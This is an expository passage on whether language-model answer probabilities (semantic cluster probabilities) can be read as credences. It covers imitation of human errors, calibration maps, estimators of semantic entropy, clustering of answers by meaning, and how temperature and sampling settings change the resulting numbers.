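As the example of Australia's capital showed, log loss pulls a base model's probabilities towards the frequencies in human writing. Sceptics base their main argument on this. *AI Deception* (2023) uses the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis as an example of a misconception that models repeat. Suppose that 60% of the texts that address the question repeat the myth and 40% deny it. A model that gave the myth a probability of 0.05, as a well-informed doctor might, would have an expected loss of 1.82, against 0.67 for a model that gave it 0.6, so training would push the first model's probability up. A perfect text predictor would therefore give the myth a probability of 0.6 whether or not anything in the network represented the myth as false.

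*TruthfulQA* (2021) called such errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely under the training distribution. It predicted that a larger model that learns this distribution better would make fewer ordinary mistakes, such as arithmetic errors, but repeat more popular myths.

The frequencies can mislead even when no one is mistaken. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. No group of people believes that bananas are typically green, so the model's probability matches neither the usual colour of bananas nor anyone's belief about it.

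Krestnikov (2026) tested the argument in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would divide its probability equally between the two. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability. It fell below 50% largely because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. In a related test where 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models scored the false solution above the correct one in 72% of problems. When 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, they did so in 90% of problems.

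With random errors, by contrast, the largest model in the main experiment, which had 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59% of the probability against all the errors that could have occurred. Training can therefore favour truth modestly beyond its frequency in the text, although the smaller models in the main experiment showed no such effect. A popular myth resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors, because many writers make the same mistake. One consistent rule that was constructed differently did lose some probability, and models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on arithmetic are a limited guide to far larger ones trained on the web. Still, the result for the consistent rule is what the imitation argument predicts in the case it was designed for.

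Krestnikov also shows how imitation can look like a preference for truth. If half the training texts contain the right answer and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong ones, a model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. A researcher who looked only at the most probable cluster would find it correct, although the model had merely reproduced its training text.

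Some evidence suggests that real models' probabilities follow human errors. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to wrong multiple-choice options with how often students chose them. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.35 or 0.18, depending on how the researchers computed the probabilities. This is weak support for the sceptic, because the correlations are low and students might choose a wrong option, and models might give it a high probability, simply because it is plausible.

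### One model, many authors

A text corpus has many authors who disagree, and a good predictor has to work out which sort of author it is continuing. Writing a for a type of author, the cluster probability can be split up:

p(c|x) = Σ p(a|x) p(c|a, x), over all types of author a

If 60% of authors always affirm the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and 40% always deny it, the model gives the myth a probability of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.6. Every author is certain, so the uncertainty is about who is writing. If the prompt begins like a rheumatology textbook, the share of authors who affirm the myth might drop to 5% and the probability to 0.05, although the model has received no new evidence about joints.

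In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia, without labelling who wrote each one. The encyclopedia had three equally common kinds of author: some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both sets, even where the two conflicted. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition, since beliefs belong only to the authors it models.

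*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) takes a similar view of base models. It describes the model as a simulator that can play countless characters and has no beliefs of its own. Its example is a game of twenty questions in which the model is asked to think of an object. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and regenerates the reply several times, the model may name different objects that all fit its earlier answers. Counting those replies would give each object a probability, but the probabilities could not be credences about which object the model chose, because it never chose one.

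Defenders might suggest prompting the model to write as an author who tells the truth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that people told to make only true statements still lie and make mistakes, so a faithful predictor would expect some false statements even after that instruction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes changing the training instead, with separate variables for "author A wrote X" and "X is true". A cluster probability from an ordinary base model corresponds to the "author A wrote X" variable.

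A better response is that predicting what authors write may require distinguishing true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) describes a one-layer model trained on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model learned to separate true from false because doing so improved its predictions of later text. This undermines the stronger claim that the distinction doesn't help a model predict text. But the model uses the distinction to predict what comes next, so after a run of myths it should give another myth a higher probability. It could represent the knuckle claim as false and still give it a probability of 0.6.

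Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, object to a broader scepticism, which infers from next-token training that models have no mental states. Explaining a model's output by its training rules out beliefs only if that explanation competes with one in terms of beliefs, and often the two don't compete. A person's action can have both a neurological and a psychological explanation, and a network might acquire beliefs in the course of learning to predict text. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the training objective settles the matter, but it doesn't show that the cluster probability is a credence. A model could have beliefs about knuckles while its answer frequencies reflected the opinions of writers. The two explanations do compete over the number itself, since a credence of 0.6 about arthritis should not fall to 0.05 merely because the prompt sounds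 like a textbook.

The imitation argument applies most directly to base models. Shanahan and colleagues say that reinforcement learning may blur the line between the simulator and its characters, and a chat model trained to answer as one assistant has far fewer authors to imitate. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) cautions against attributing beliefs to simple chatbots but predicts that doing so will become more appropriate as systems grow richer. Wagner and Abend's argument applies to chat models instead, because training a single assistant to give the best answer concentrates the probability on its best guess, however uncertain that guess is.

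The number can be useful even if it isn't a credence. Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating an answer many times to see whether the model is making things up, in which case the meanings vary widely, or playing a character who sincerely holds a false belief, in which case they hardly vary. Their example is a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, which names France as champion. Its cluster probability for France would be close to 1, and on their account the belief would be that of a well-informed person in 2018.

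## The case that it is raw data from which a confidence can be estimated

On this intermediate reading, a cluster probability, such as the 0.9 for Paris, is raw data from which a confidence can be estimated, even if it is a poor measure of confidence when taken at face value. A researcher fits a function from such probabilities to some target and reports the function's output instead of 0.9. The raw probability need not be a degree of belief, as long as it varies regularly with the target.

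### Reading 0.9 as 0.7

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 questions with known answers and works out the model's semantic confidence for each. On 200 of them it is about 0.9, and the leading answer is right on 140 of those, or 70%. The next time the semantic confidence is 0.9, the researcher reports 0.7. With invented figures, the whole map might look like this:

| Semantic confidence | Questions | Leading answer right | Read as |
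|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 |
| about 0.7 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 |
| about 0.9 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |
| about 1.0 | 400 | 340 | 0.85 |

This method, histogram binning, replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its band. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes two alternatives. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting step function that never falls as confidence rises. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a and b:

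new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Here logit(c) is log(c/(1 − c)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. If b = 0 and a = 0.386, the map turns 0.9 into 0.70 and 0.6 into 0.54. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tried these three maps and temperature scaling on several confidence signals, including semantic uncertainty. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons.

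A Platt map with a positive a also leaves the order of the answers unchanged, as *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out. It can therefore correct the values without improving discrimination. None of the three maps can give different values to two questions that both start at 0.9.

### Measuring and eliciting

Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a model's credence from eliciting a probability that engineers can make useful. A measurement is correct if it matches a state the model is already in, whereas an elicited number only has to serve its purpose. For example, developers might train a model to attach probabilities to its assertions so that readers know how much weight to give them. Any observable signal can be used for this if it is calibrated.

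Measuring a model's credence and estimating how likely its answer is to be right can require different numbers. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.9 in each of the 200 leading answers in the example, of which 140 are right. The model is overconfident. A correct measurement of its credence would be 0.9, but a user deciding whether to rely on an answer would want 0.7, the proportion that are right. Fitting the map to accuracy removes the overconfidence that a measurement should reveal, and after a perfect correction every model would look calibrated, whatever its credences were.

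Suppose instead that the model has a credence of 0.7 in each answer but gives its best guess nine times in ten. The map then recovers the credence exactly. The researcher has the same data in both cases, 140 right answers out of 200, so the researcher cannot tell from the data whether the map has measured a credence or replaced one.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses g for the cluster probability and c for the model's credence that the answer is correct. Sampling introduces chance into g, whereas c reflects uncertainty about the world. On the intermediate reading, c only has to be some function of g, not equal to it, but fitting that function requires cases where c is known.

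### Recovering a known posterior

In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon avoids the problem by choosing a different target, the posterior probability of each possible state of the world given the evidence. A separate probability model defines this posterior in advance, without using the language model.

Dixon's medical example shows how the mapping works. The researcher first groups the phrases by meaning, using a list fixed beforehand. The two phrases for an urgent case total 0.60, as before, while "routine follow-up" has 0.25, "insufficient information" 0.10 and all other replies 0.05. Leaving out the other replies and rescaling the rest gives 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The researcher also records the share left out, because a large one would mean that the list misses much of what the model might write.

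The next step is to take the logarithm of each probability's ratio to that of "insufficient information", which gives log(0.60/0.10), or 1.79, for "urgent" and log(0.25/0.10), or 0.92, for "routine". A linear map then multiplies this pair by a matrix and adds constants, all fitted on other cases whose posteriors are known. Converting the result back to probabilities gives the estimate, which in Dixon's illustration is 0.51 for "urgent", 0.48 for "routine" and 0.01 for "insufficient information". "Urgent" had a clear lead before the map was applied, but is now nearly tied with "routine".

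The main experiment used 520 artificial scenarios about financial markets, with three possible states: Bull (favourable), Bear (weakening or mixed) and Crisis. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, received the prior probabilities of the states, a verbal definition of each, and evidence about earnings, credit, funding, economic activity and volatility. They had to reply with a one-letter code for a state. Dixon recorded the probabilities of the codes five times per scenario, and used 240 scenarios to fit the map, 80 to choose its form, 100 to set margins of error and 100 for the final test.

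Only three codes were allowed, so each cluster contained a single string. The experiment is therefore a good test of the map but hardly tests the grouping of free text by meaning, and Dixon makes no claim about unrestricted answers.

A companion paper on the same data, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026), prints two records for GPT-4.1-mini that differ only in whether funding was "easy" or "normal". The table adds the entropy of each distribution, calculated with natural logarithms.

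| Funding | Model: Bull | Model: Bear | Model's entropy | Posterior: Bull | Posterior entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Normal | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

Normal funding is weaker evidence for a Bull market, so the posterior becomes less certain, but the model's probabilities become more concentrated, and on the wrong state. Across the whole study, the raw entropy, which measures how widely the model's probabilities were spread, had almost no linear relationship with the posterior entropy, which measures how uncertain the market's state was given the evidence. The correlation was about −0.001. After calibration it was 0.742, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

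The map changed the second record's 97% for Bear into 81% for Bull. Its input is only the code probabilities, not the evidence, so the change had to depend on the small probabilities left for the other two codes. An estimate that reverses the answer the model almost always gives may be a good estimate of the market, but it is hard to see it as an estimate of the model's confidence.

### How accurate and stable the estimates were

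Dixon measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For an estimated distribution p, a reference distribution q and their average m, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

The divergence is 0 when p and q are identical and 0.69 when they have nothing in common. On the test scenarios, calibration reduced the mean divergence from 0.190 to 0.039 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.151 to 0.037 for GPT-4o-mini. The remaining error is not negligible, since 0.039 is the divergence between forecasts of 80% and 54% on a question with two possible answers.

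Most of the distortion was systematic. A map fitted on only 30 scenarios reduced the error for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.045. Repeating the readings would barely have helped, because at least 98% of the remaining error, on a squared log-ratio scale, stayed the same across the five repetitions.

Conformal coverage tests whether the stated margins of error are wide enough. Dixon set aside 100 scenarios to choose a radius intended to contain 90% of the errors. The region around each new estimate includes every distribution within that radius, and it should contain the true posterior about 90% of the time if new scenarios resemble the old ones. It did so in 94 of the 100 test scenarios for GPT-4.1-mini and 90 for GPT-4o-mini. But the regions are wide. With two possible states, the GPT-4.1-mini region around an estimate of 90% has a radius of 0.137 and extends down to about 42%.

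Dixon also tested the estimate's stability on 24 scenarios, each read twice. When the prompt was paraphrased, the estimate stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 100% for GPT-4o-mini. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the states, which adds no information, reduced those figures to 70.8% and 81.3%, so a map fitted with one order can't simply be reused with another.

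Changes in the evidence had larger effects. Removing the evidence raised the error by 0.173 and 0.200, more than calibration had reduced it on average. In a further test on 12 scenarios per model, Dixon replaced one piece of evidence with a contradictory one, and the estimate moved in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of cases. An irrelevant administrative sentence moved the estimate only slightly. The code probabilities thus carried information about the evidence, even where their face values were badly wrong.

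Token probabilities also carried information that the models' stated confidence did not. On 200 market commentaries with manually checked labels, the state a model gave the highest probability was correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% when the same model wrote out its probabilities as numbers. This favours using token probabilities as data, though a better predictor of the labels need not be a better measure of belief.

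### Whose confidence it is

The recalibrated number depends on the questions used to fit the map. Suppose that 100 of the 200 questions at 0.9 in the first example were about famous films and 100 were about obscure ones. The model answered 92 of the questions about famous films correctly and 48 of those about obscure films, 140 in total. A map fitted to all 200 questions converts 0.9 to 0.70. A map fitted only to the questions about famous films converts it to 0.92, and one fitted only to those about obscure films converts it to 0.48.

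The model's weights and answers are the same in all three cases. Only the researcher's knowledge of where the next question comes from changes. The 0.70 is therefore best understood as the credence a user should have that the model's answer is right, given the answer's cluster probability and the model's record on similar questions. Similarly, a bookmaker who has followed a tipster for years can have a credence that the tipster's next pick is right, and it may be very different from the tipster's own.

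Dixon's target is specific to each scenario, which makes it less crude than average accuracy, but the same argument applies. The posterior depends on how strongly each kind of evidence is assumed to favour each state. The printed prompt doesn't give the models those figures, so a careful reader could reasonably reach a different posterior. If Dixon had assumed that volatility was a more reliable sign of a Bear market, the target and the map would have changed while the models' outputs stayed the same. Dixon accepts this limit, disclaims access to a model's "true belief", and asks for new validation whenever the model, prompt or subject changes.

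Some maps do transfer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applied maps fitted in some languages to mathematics problems in others, and its main method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.08, from 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But a version based on token probabilities did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when moved between two sets of mathematics problems. A map that transfers is more useful, but that doesn't make its output the model's own credence, since a bookmaker's correction might also work for several sports.

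Someone could build the map into a product that withholds any answer whose corrected confidence is below 0.6. The corrected number would then affect what the whole system does, which is part of what a credence is supposed to do. It would still have no effect on the network's inferences or on the answers it generates. Training a model with rewards for calibration is different, because it changes the network itself.

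### Instruments need calibrating too

Defenders of a measurement reading can reply that every instrument needs calibrating. A thermocouple, a sensor made of two joined metals, produces a voltage, which engineers convert into a temperature with a fitted curve. The result is still the temperature of the object, not the engineer's opinion about it. Needing a similar conversion therefore doesn't disqualify the cluster probability as a measurement.

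The reply is correct about that, but the analogy fails because the maps are not fitted to the quantity they are supposed to measure. Engineers calibrate a thermocouple against objects of known temperature, such as melting ice. The maps above were fitted to whether answers were right or to a posterior computed from market evidence. Neither is a known credence of the model, only a standard for what its credence ought to be.

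The analogy would hold if researchers had independent estimates of the model's credences. Smolin and Wilder's hidden number, inferred from a model's bets and other decisions, could be one such estimate. A map from cluster probabilities to that number would describe the model, and would keep its overconfidence instead of correcting it. Using this map would also mean treating the decisions as better evidence than the cluster probabilities, so the probabilities would be useful only where answers were easier to collect than bets.

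## How far the number depends on the way it is computed

A cluster probability can be interpreted as a credence, a habit of writing or raw data only if there is a single number to interpret. In theory there is, because the string probabilities in a cluster have exactly one sum once a researcher has fixed the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and a rule for grouping answers. But nobody can list all the strings, so researchers have to estimate the sum, and their methods give different results.

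Some of the differences are measurement errors, which more samples or better code would remove, so they don't count against the credence reading. Others come from choices of definition, such as whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" are the same answer. More sampling can't settle those choices, so anyone who takes the number to be the model's credence has to say which definition gives that credence.

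### Five answers, several probabilities

An example in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the methods can diverge. A model has to name the monarch for whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial*. Five samples yield "george vi", with a string probability of 0.4, and "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii", with 0.1 each. The total is 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for strings that were not sampled. In a second version, the sampled strings have half these probabilities, which leaves 0.6 for the rest.

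The table gives the probability of the George VI cluster, computed by four methods. The last distributes the unseen probability as explained below.

| Method | Unseen strings hold 0.2 | Unseen strings hold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the answers (2 of 5) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Add up string probabilities | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Add up and rescale to 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Share out the unseen probability | 0.54 | 0.37 |
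| Range that must contain the true value | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.85 |

The last row follows from arithmetic, because the cluster's probability is at least the total probability of its known strings and at most that total plus the probability of all unseen strings. The count in the first version is therefore too low, which can easily happen with five samples.

### Counting and adding

Counting is right on average, but a small sample can be far off. For a true cluster probability p and n samples, the standard deviation of the estimate is

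√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the model gives a meaning a probability of 0.7, the standard error of a sampled estimate is about 0.145 with 10 samples and 0.065 with 50. With 10 samples, the estimate will be 0.5 or lower, or 0.9 or higher, about three times in ten.

Semantic confidence is also biased upward, because it uses whichever cluster came out largest. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, the larger cluster in a sample of ten has an average share of 0.62, so one answer will usually appear more probable than the other.

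Adding the probabilities of sampled strings uses information that counting them leaves out. If one sampled string has a probability of 0.95, that sample alone shows that its cluster has a probability of at least 0.95. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, built an estimator on this idea. It starts with a distribution over possible cluster probabilities, updates it on the counts, and rules out any value for a cluster that is below the total probability of the known strings in it. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to detect wrong answers equally well.

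Such sums are accurate only if the recorded probabilities are. Ciosek and colleagues found that the code of Farquhar and colleagues left out the probability of the token that ends an answer. Without that token, the figure for "Paris" also covers "Paris, of course" and every other string that begins with "Paris", so adding the figures for the two strings counts some probability twice. The totals occasionally exceeded 1. The code also sometimes put identical strings in different clusters. Ciosek and colleagues corrected both errors.

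Counting and adding often agree once the sums are rescaled. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on five models and four sets of questions. They measured the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two methods give to any group of clusters. Its average ranged from 0.001 to 0.053. Some of this agreement is automatic, because both methods give 1 when all the answers share a meaning. But the distance stayed small even on biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers. With ten samples, chance affects the result more than the choice between these two methods does.

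### Length normalisation

Long answers have tiny string probabilities, and many researchers compensate by replacing the probability of an answer of N tokens with the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

score(s) = p(s|x)^(1/N)

With length normalisation, a one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.001 scores 0.001^(1/10), also about 0.5, although the model writes the first answer 500 times as often. If these are the only two sampled answers and they differ in meaning, rescaling the scores to sum to 1 gives each meaning a probability of about 0.5. Without length normalisation, the probabilities would be 0.998 and 0.002.

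The scores also don't add up like probabilities, since three such answers in one cluster total 1.5. Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide by the total of all clusters. This makes the results sum to 1 but doesn't turn them back into estimates of how often the model expresses each meaning. They acknowledge that length normalisation has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

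The effect of the computation method on error detection varies. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. For a small Llama 3.2 model on questions from Google searches, with five samples each, Ciosek and colleagues report 0.732 for counting, 0.733 for adding with length normalisation and 0.691 for adding without it. Length-normalised scores tend to be close together, so adding them may give similar results to counting. But with two samples, adding without normalisation scored highest.

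These results don't help decide which number is the credence, because a score can flag errors well without being a probability. Length normalisation is a choice of definition, but a defender of the credence reading can reject it.

### The entropy formula of 2023

Kuhn and colleagues defined semantic entropy correctly, but the formula they gave for estimating it from samples averages the log probability over the distinct clusters:

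SE(x) ≈ −(1/K) Σ log p(c|x), over the K clusters found

For two clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this formula gives (0.105 + 2.303)/2, or about 1.20. The true entropy is 0.33, and the maximum for two clusters is 0.69. The formula fails because it gives the rare cluster as much weight as the common one. Averaging over ten samples instead, nine of which would typically fall in the large cluster, gives (9 × 0.105 + 2.303)/10, or about 0.33.

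Kuhn and colleagues call the estimator unbiased, but for a fixed number of clusters it gives lower values to more even splits, the reverse of entropy. An even split between two clusters gets 0.69, the lowest possible value, while a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gets 2.31, though its entropy is 0.06. The estimator still separates one cluster from many, since its value for K clusters is never below log K. That may be why it worked in practice. Counting the distinct meanings had an AUROC of 0.79 on the trivia questions, not far below the 0.83 for semantic entropy.

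In their Methods section, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the formula with one that weights each cluster's log probability by its rescaled probability, which gives 0.33 in the example. The mistake concerned only the entropy, so it does not affect whether a cluster probability is a credence.

### Answers that never came up

The corrected formula still tends to underestimate entropy, because a small sample misses rare meanings. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose second most common meaning is half as probable as the most common, the third is a third as probable, and so on. With only five possible meanings, the rarest would appear less than once on average in ten samples.

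Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. One of their methods, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of species seen only once. Suppose ten answers fall into four clusters by meaning, with 6, 2, 1 and 1 answers. Two of the ten answers have a meaning that appeared once, so the estimated coverage of the sample is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8, and the estimated number of meanings is 4/0.8, or 5.

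McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with one based on how strongly the answers entail each other, and used the result to correct the entropy. They took the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. With ten samples, their method had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For one model on the biomedical questions, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73, which is still large. The correction can also overshoot. On three questions where a very rare meaning turned up early, the corrected entropy was about ten times too high.

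Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues include the unseen probability, which rescaling discards. With rescaling, both versions of the Walton example have an entropy of 1.55 bits (the paper prints 2), even though the sample covers 80% of the probability in the first and 40% in the second. Their method, evidential semantic entropy, assigns the unseen probability to "any answer at all" and divides it equally among five possibilities: George VI, Elizabeth II, some other Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anyone else. In the first version, George VI gets 0.5 plus a fifth of 0.2, or 0.54. The entropies become 1.83 and 2.20 bits, so the second version counts as more uncertain.

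Across 40 combinations of model and question set, the method beat each of seven others significantly more often than not, usually by a small margin. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.832, against 0.817 for ordinary semantic entropy. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested only short answers, because with long ones almost all the probability is unseen. Even with short answers, the unseen probability reached 0.998 for a question about which mountain's peak is farthest from the Earth's centre.

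The equal division is arbitrary as an estimate of the cluster probability itself. If "anyone else" were split into ten separate monarchs, there would be 14 possibilities, and George VI would drop from 0.54 to 0.51 in the first version and from 0.37 to 0.29 in the second, even though the model hadn't changed. A defender of the credence reading would do better to count more samples, since unseen answers don't bias the count for a given cluster.

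### Which answers mean the same

All these methods take the clusters as given. The classifier of Kuhn and colleagues matched their hand labels more than 92% of the time, but only 61% of the time in a separate check at a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense. Mistakes can also make the clusters depend on the order of the samples. Suppose the classifier matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, all three end up in one cluster, but if A comes first, the classifier compares C only with A, so C starts its own cluster.

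McCabe and colleagues tested several grouping methods on 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". One person sorted 100 answers to each question by meaning. The table shows how often each method agreed with that person on whether two answers belonged together.

| Method | Answers had several meanings | Answers had one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment judged by GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 80% |
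| Entailment judged by a small classifier | 85% | 89% |
| Distance between embeddings, strict threshold | 82% | 77% |
| Distance between embeddings, loose threshold | 66% | 76% |

When all the answers meant the same thing, even the best method separated 11% of the pairs. If it did so by splitting one cluster in two, a true probability of 1 would appear as about 0.94, or as 0.89 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A single annotator is a weak basis for a standard, but errors of this size are comparable to the sampling error with 50 answers.

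Entailment between two answers often fails when one adds a trivial detail. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives an example in which the classifier separates "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" from a sentence that says they provide energy "to cells in the body". The paper proposes averaging the similarity between all pairs of answers instead. This method doesn't form clusters, so it gives no particular answer a probability that could be a credence in it.

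*Embedding Semantic Entropy* still groups answers into clusters, but does so by distance. Each cluster is centred on one of the answers, and a threshold limits the average distance of the others from it. The method had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 settings, but the researchers chose the threshold separately for each model and dataset, by testing which value best separated right answers from wrong ones. The average threshold was 0.11 for one model and 0.23 for another, so the same ten answers could form different clusters depending on which model wrote them.

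The procedure as described also returns a single cluster only if all the embeddings are practically identical. Ten differently worded answers that all mean Paris would therefore form at least two clusters, and no cluster could have a probability of 1. This may do little harm to a warning score, but it makes the cluster probabilities poor candidates for credences. They fit much better with the view that the number is raw data.

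Even a perfect judge of meaning would have to decide how finely to divide the answers. Farquhar and colleagues give three answers about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, one saying 1998 and two saying 1 October 1998. Strict bidirectional entailment separates the year from the exact date, since the year doesn't imply the day, and the exact date gets a probability of 0.67. For biographies, the same researchers used a looser test, which matches two answers if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. Under that test, all three answers form one cluster with a probability of 1. But the looser test can't always produce consistent groups, because "1998" would match both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which contradict each other.

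A defender can reply that there is no need to choose between the year and the day, because a believer has a credence in each. Each answer could then count towards every proposition it implies. If two of three answers give 1 October 1998 and the third gives only "1998", the year gets 3/3 and the exact date 2/3. But "some other date" gets 0, because no answer implies it. The probabilities of "1 October 1998" and "some other date" then add up to 2/3, but the probability axioms require 1.

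Evidence theory, the framework behind evidential semantic entropy, allows for such gaps by leaving some probability on a vague answer without dividing it among the specific ones. A defender who wants a single credence has to divide that probability by some convention. Otherwise, the defender can say only that the credence in 1 October lies between 0.67 and 1. The problem hardly arises for a question such as who directed *Fight Club*, because nearly every answer names one person.

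## How temperature and decoding settings change the number

A researcher who has decided how to group answers and add up their probabilities still has to choose decoding settings, which control how the model samples answers. The best known is temperature, which can make the answers more uniform or more varied. Decoding settings change the groups' probabilities and can change which group is the most probable.

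### Temperature, top-k and top-p

The softmax function turns the network's scores into token probabilities. With a score x_k for token k and a temperature T, the probability of the token is

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T), over all tokens i

At temperature 1, the token probabilities are the ordinary softmax of the model's scores. Any other temperature T has the same effect as raising each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them before rescaling. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gives the two limits. As T approaches 0, the top-scoring token gets all the probability and the entropy falls to zero. As T grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely.

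Two other common settings remove tokens from the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. The program then draws from the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

### Temperature acts on strings, not on meanings

Suppose a user asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The model can give answer A, that he did not, by replying "No", which has a probability of 0.4. It can give answer B, that he did, by replying "Yes", "Sure" or "Absolutely", which have a probability of 0.2 each. Each reply is a single token, and no other reply is possible.

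| Setting | A (he did not) | B (he did) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

At temperature 0.5, before rescaling, "No" gets 0.4², or 0.16, and the three ways of saying yes together get 3 × 0.2², or 0.12. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.57 and 0.43. "No" is more likely than yes below a temperature of about 0.63, and less likely above it. The network's weights and the question stay the same, but a researcher who took the cluster probability for a credence would conclude at one setting that the model believes Fincher directed the film, and at another that it doesn't.

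This reversal could not happen if the temperature were applied directly to the meanings. Squaring 0.6 and 0.4 and rescaling gives 0.69 and 0.31, so B would stay ahead. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied a temperature in this way to confidences a model had stated in words. On medical exam questions, the best temperature was about 47.9, which compressed confidences between 0.5 and 1 into a range from 0.50 to 0.62 but kept their order.

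The reversal also depends on where the phrasings diverge. If the three ways of saying yes are "Yes", "Yes, he did" and "Yes, definitely", again with a probability of 0.2 each, they share a first token that has a probability of 0.6. At temperature 0.5 that token's probability rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, and B's lead grows. The string probabilities at temperature 1 are the same in both versions, but at temperature 0.5 the cluster probability of B is 0.43 when the phrasings start with different tokens and 0.69 when they start with the same one.

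Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature is not the same as sharpening the distribution over whole strings. In their example, one string begins with *a* and has a probability of 0.40, while two strings begin with *b* and have 0.25 each. Squaring the string probabilities favours *a*, by 0.160 to 0.125. A temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities instead, which favours *b*, by 0.250 to 0.160, because it adds the probabilities of the two *b* strings before squaring. The distribution at that temperature therefore can't be described simply as a more confident version of the same opinion.

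*Learned Hallucination Detection* points out that the probabilities an inference program returns may not be the ones it samples from. The program can draw tokens at temperature 0.5 and report their probabilities at temperature 1. In the first version of the example, a researcher who counted answers would then find A more likely, while one who added up the reported probabilities would find B more likely.

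### Whether a credence can depend on a user's setting

Keeling and Street object that the consistency of a model's answers might reflect the user's choices more than the model's confidence. If a model has credences, they should be encoded in its weights. But the user picks the temperature, and every temperature gives a different distribution of answers. The user can also set top-p, and a value of p close to 0 would make almost any model give nearly the same answer every time.

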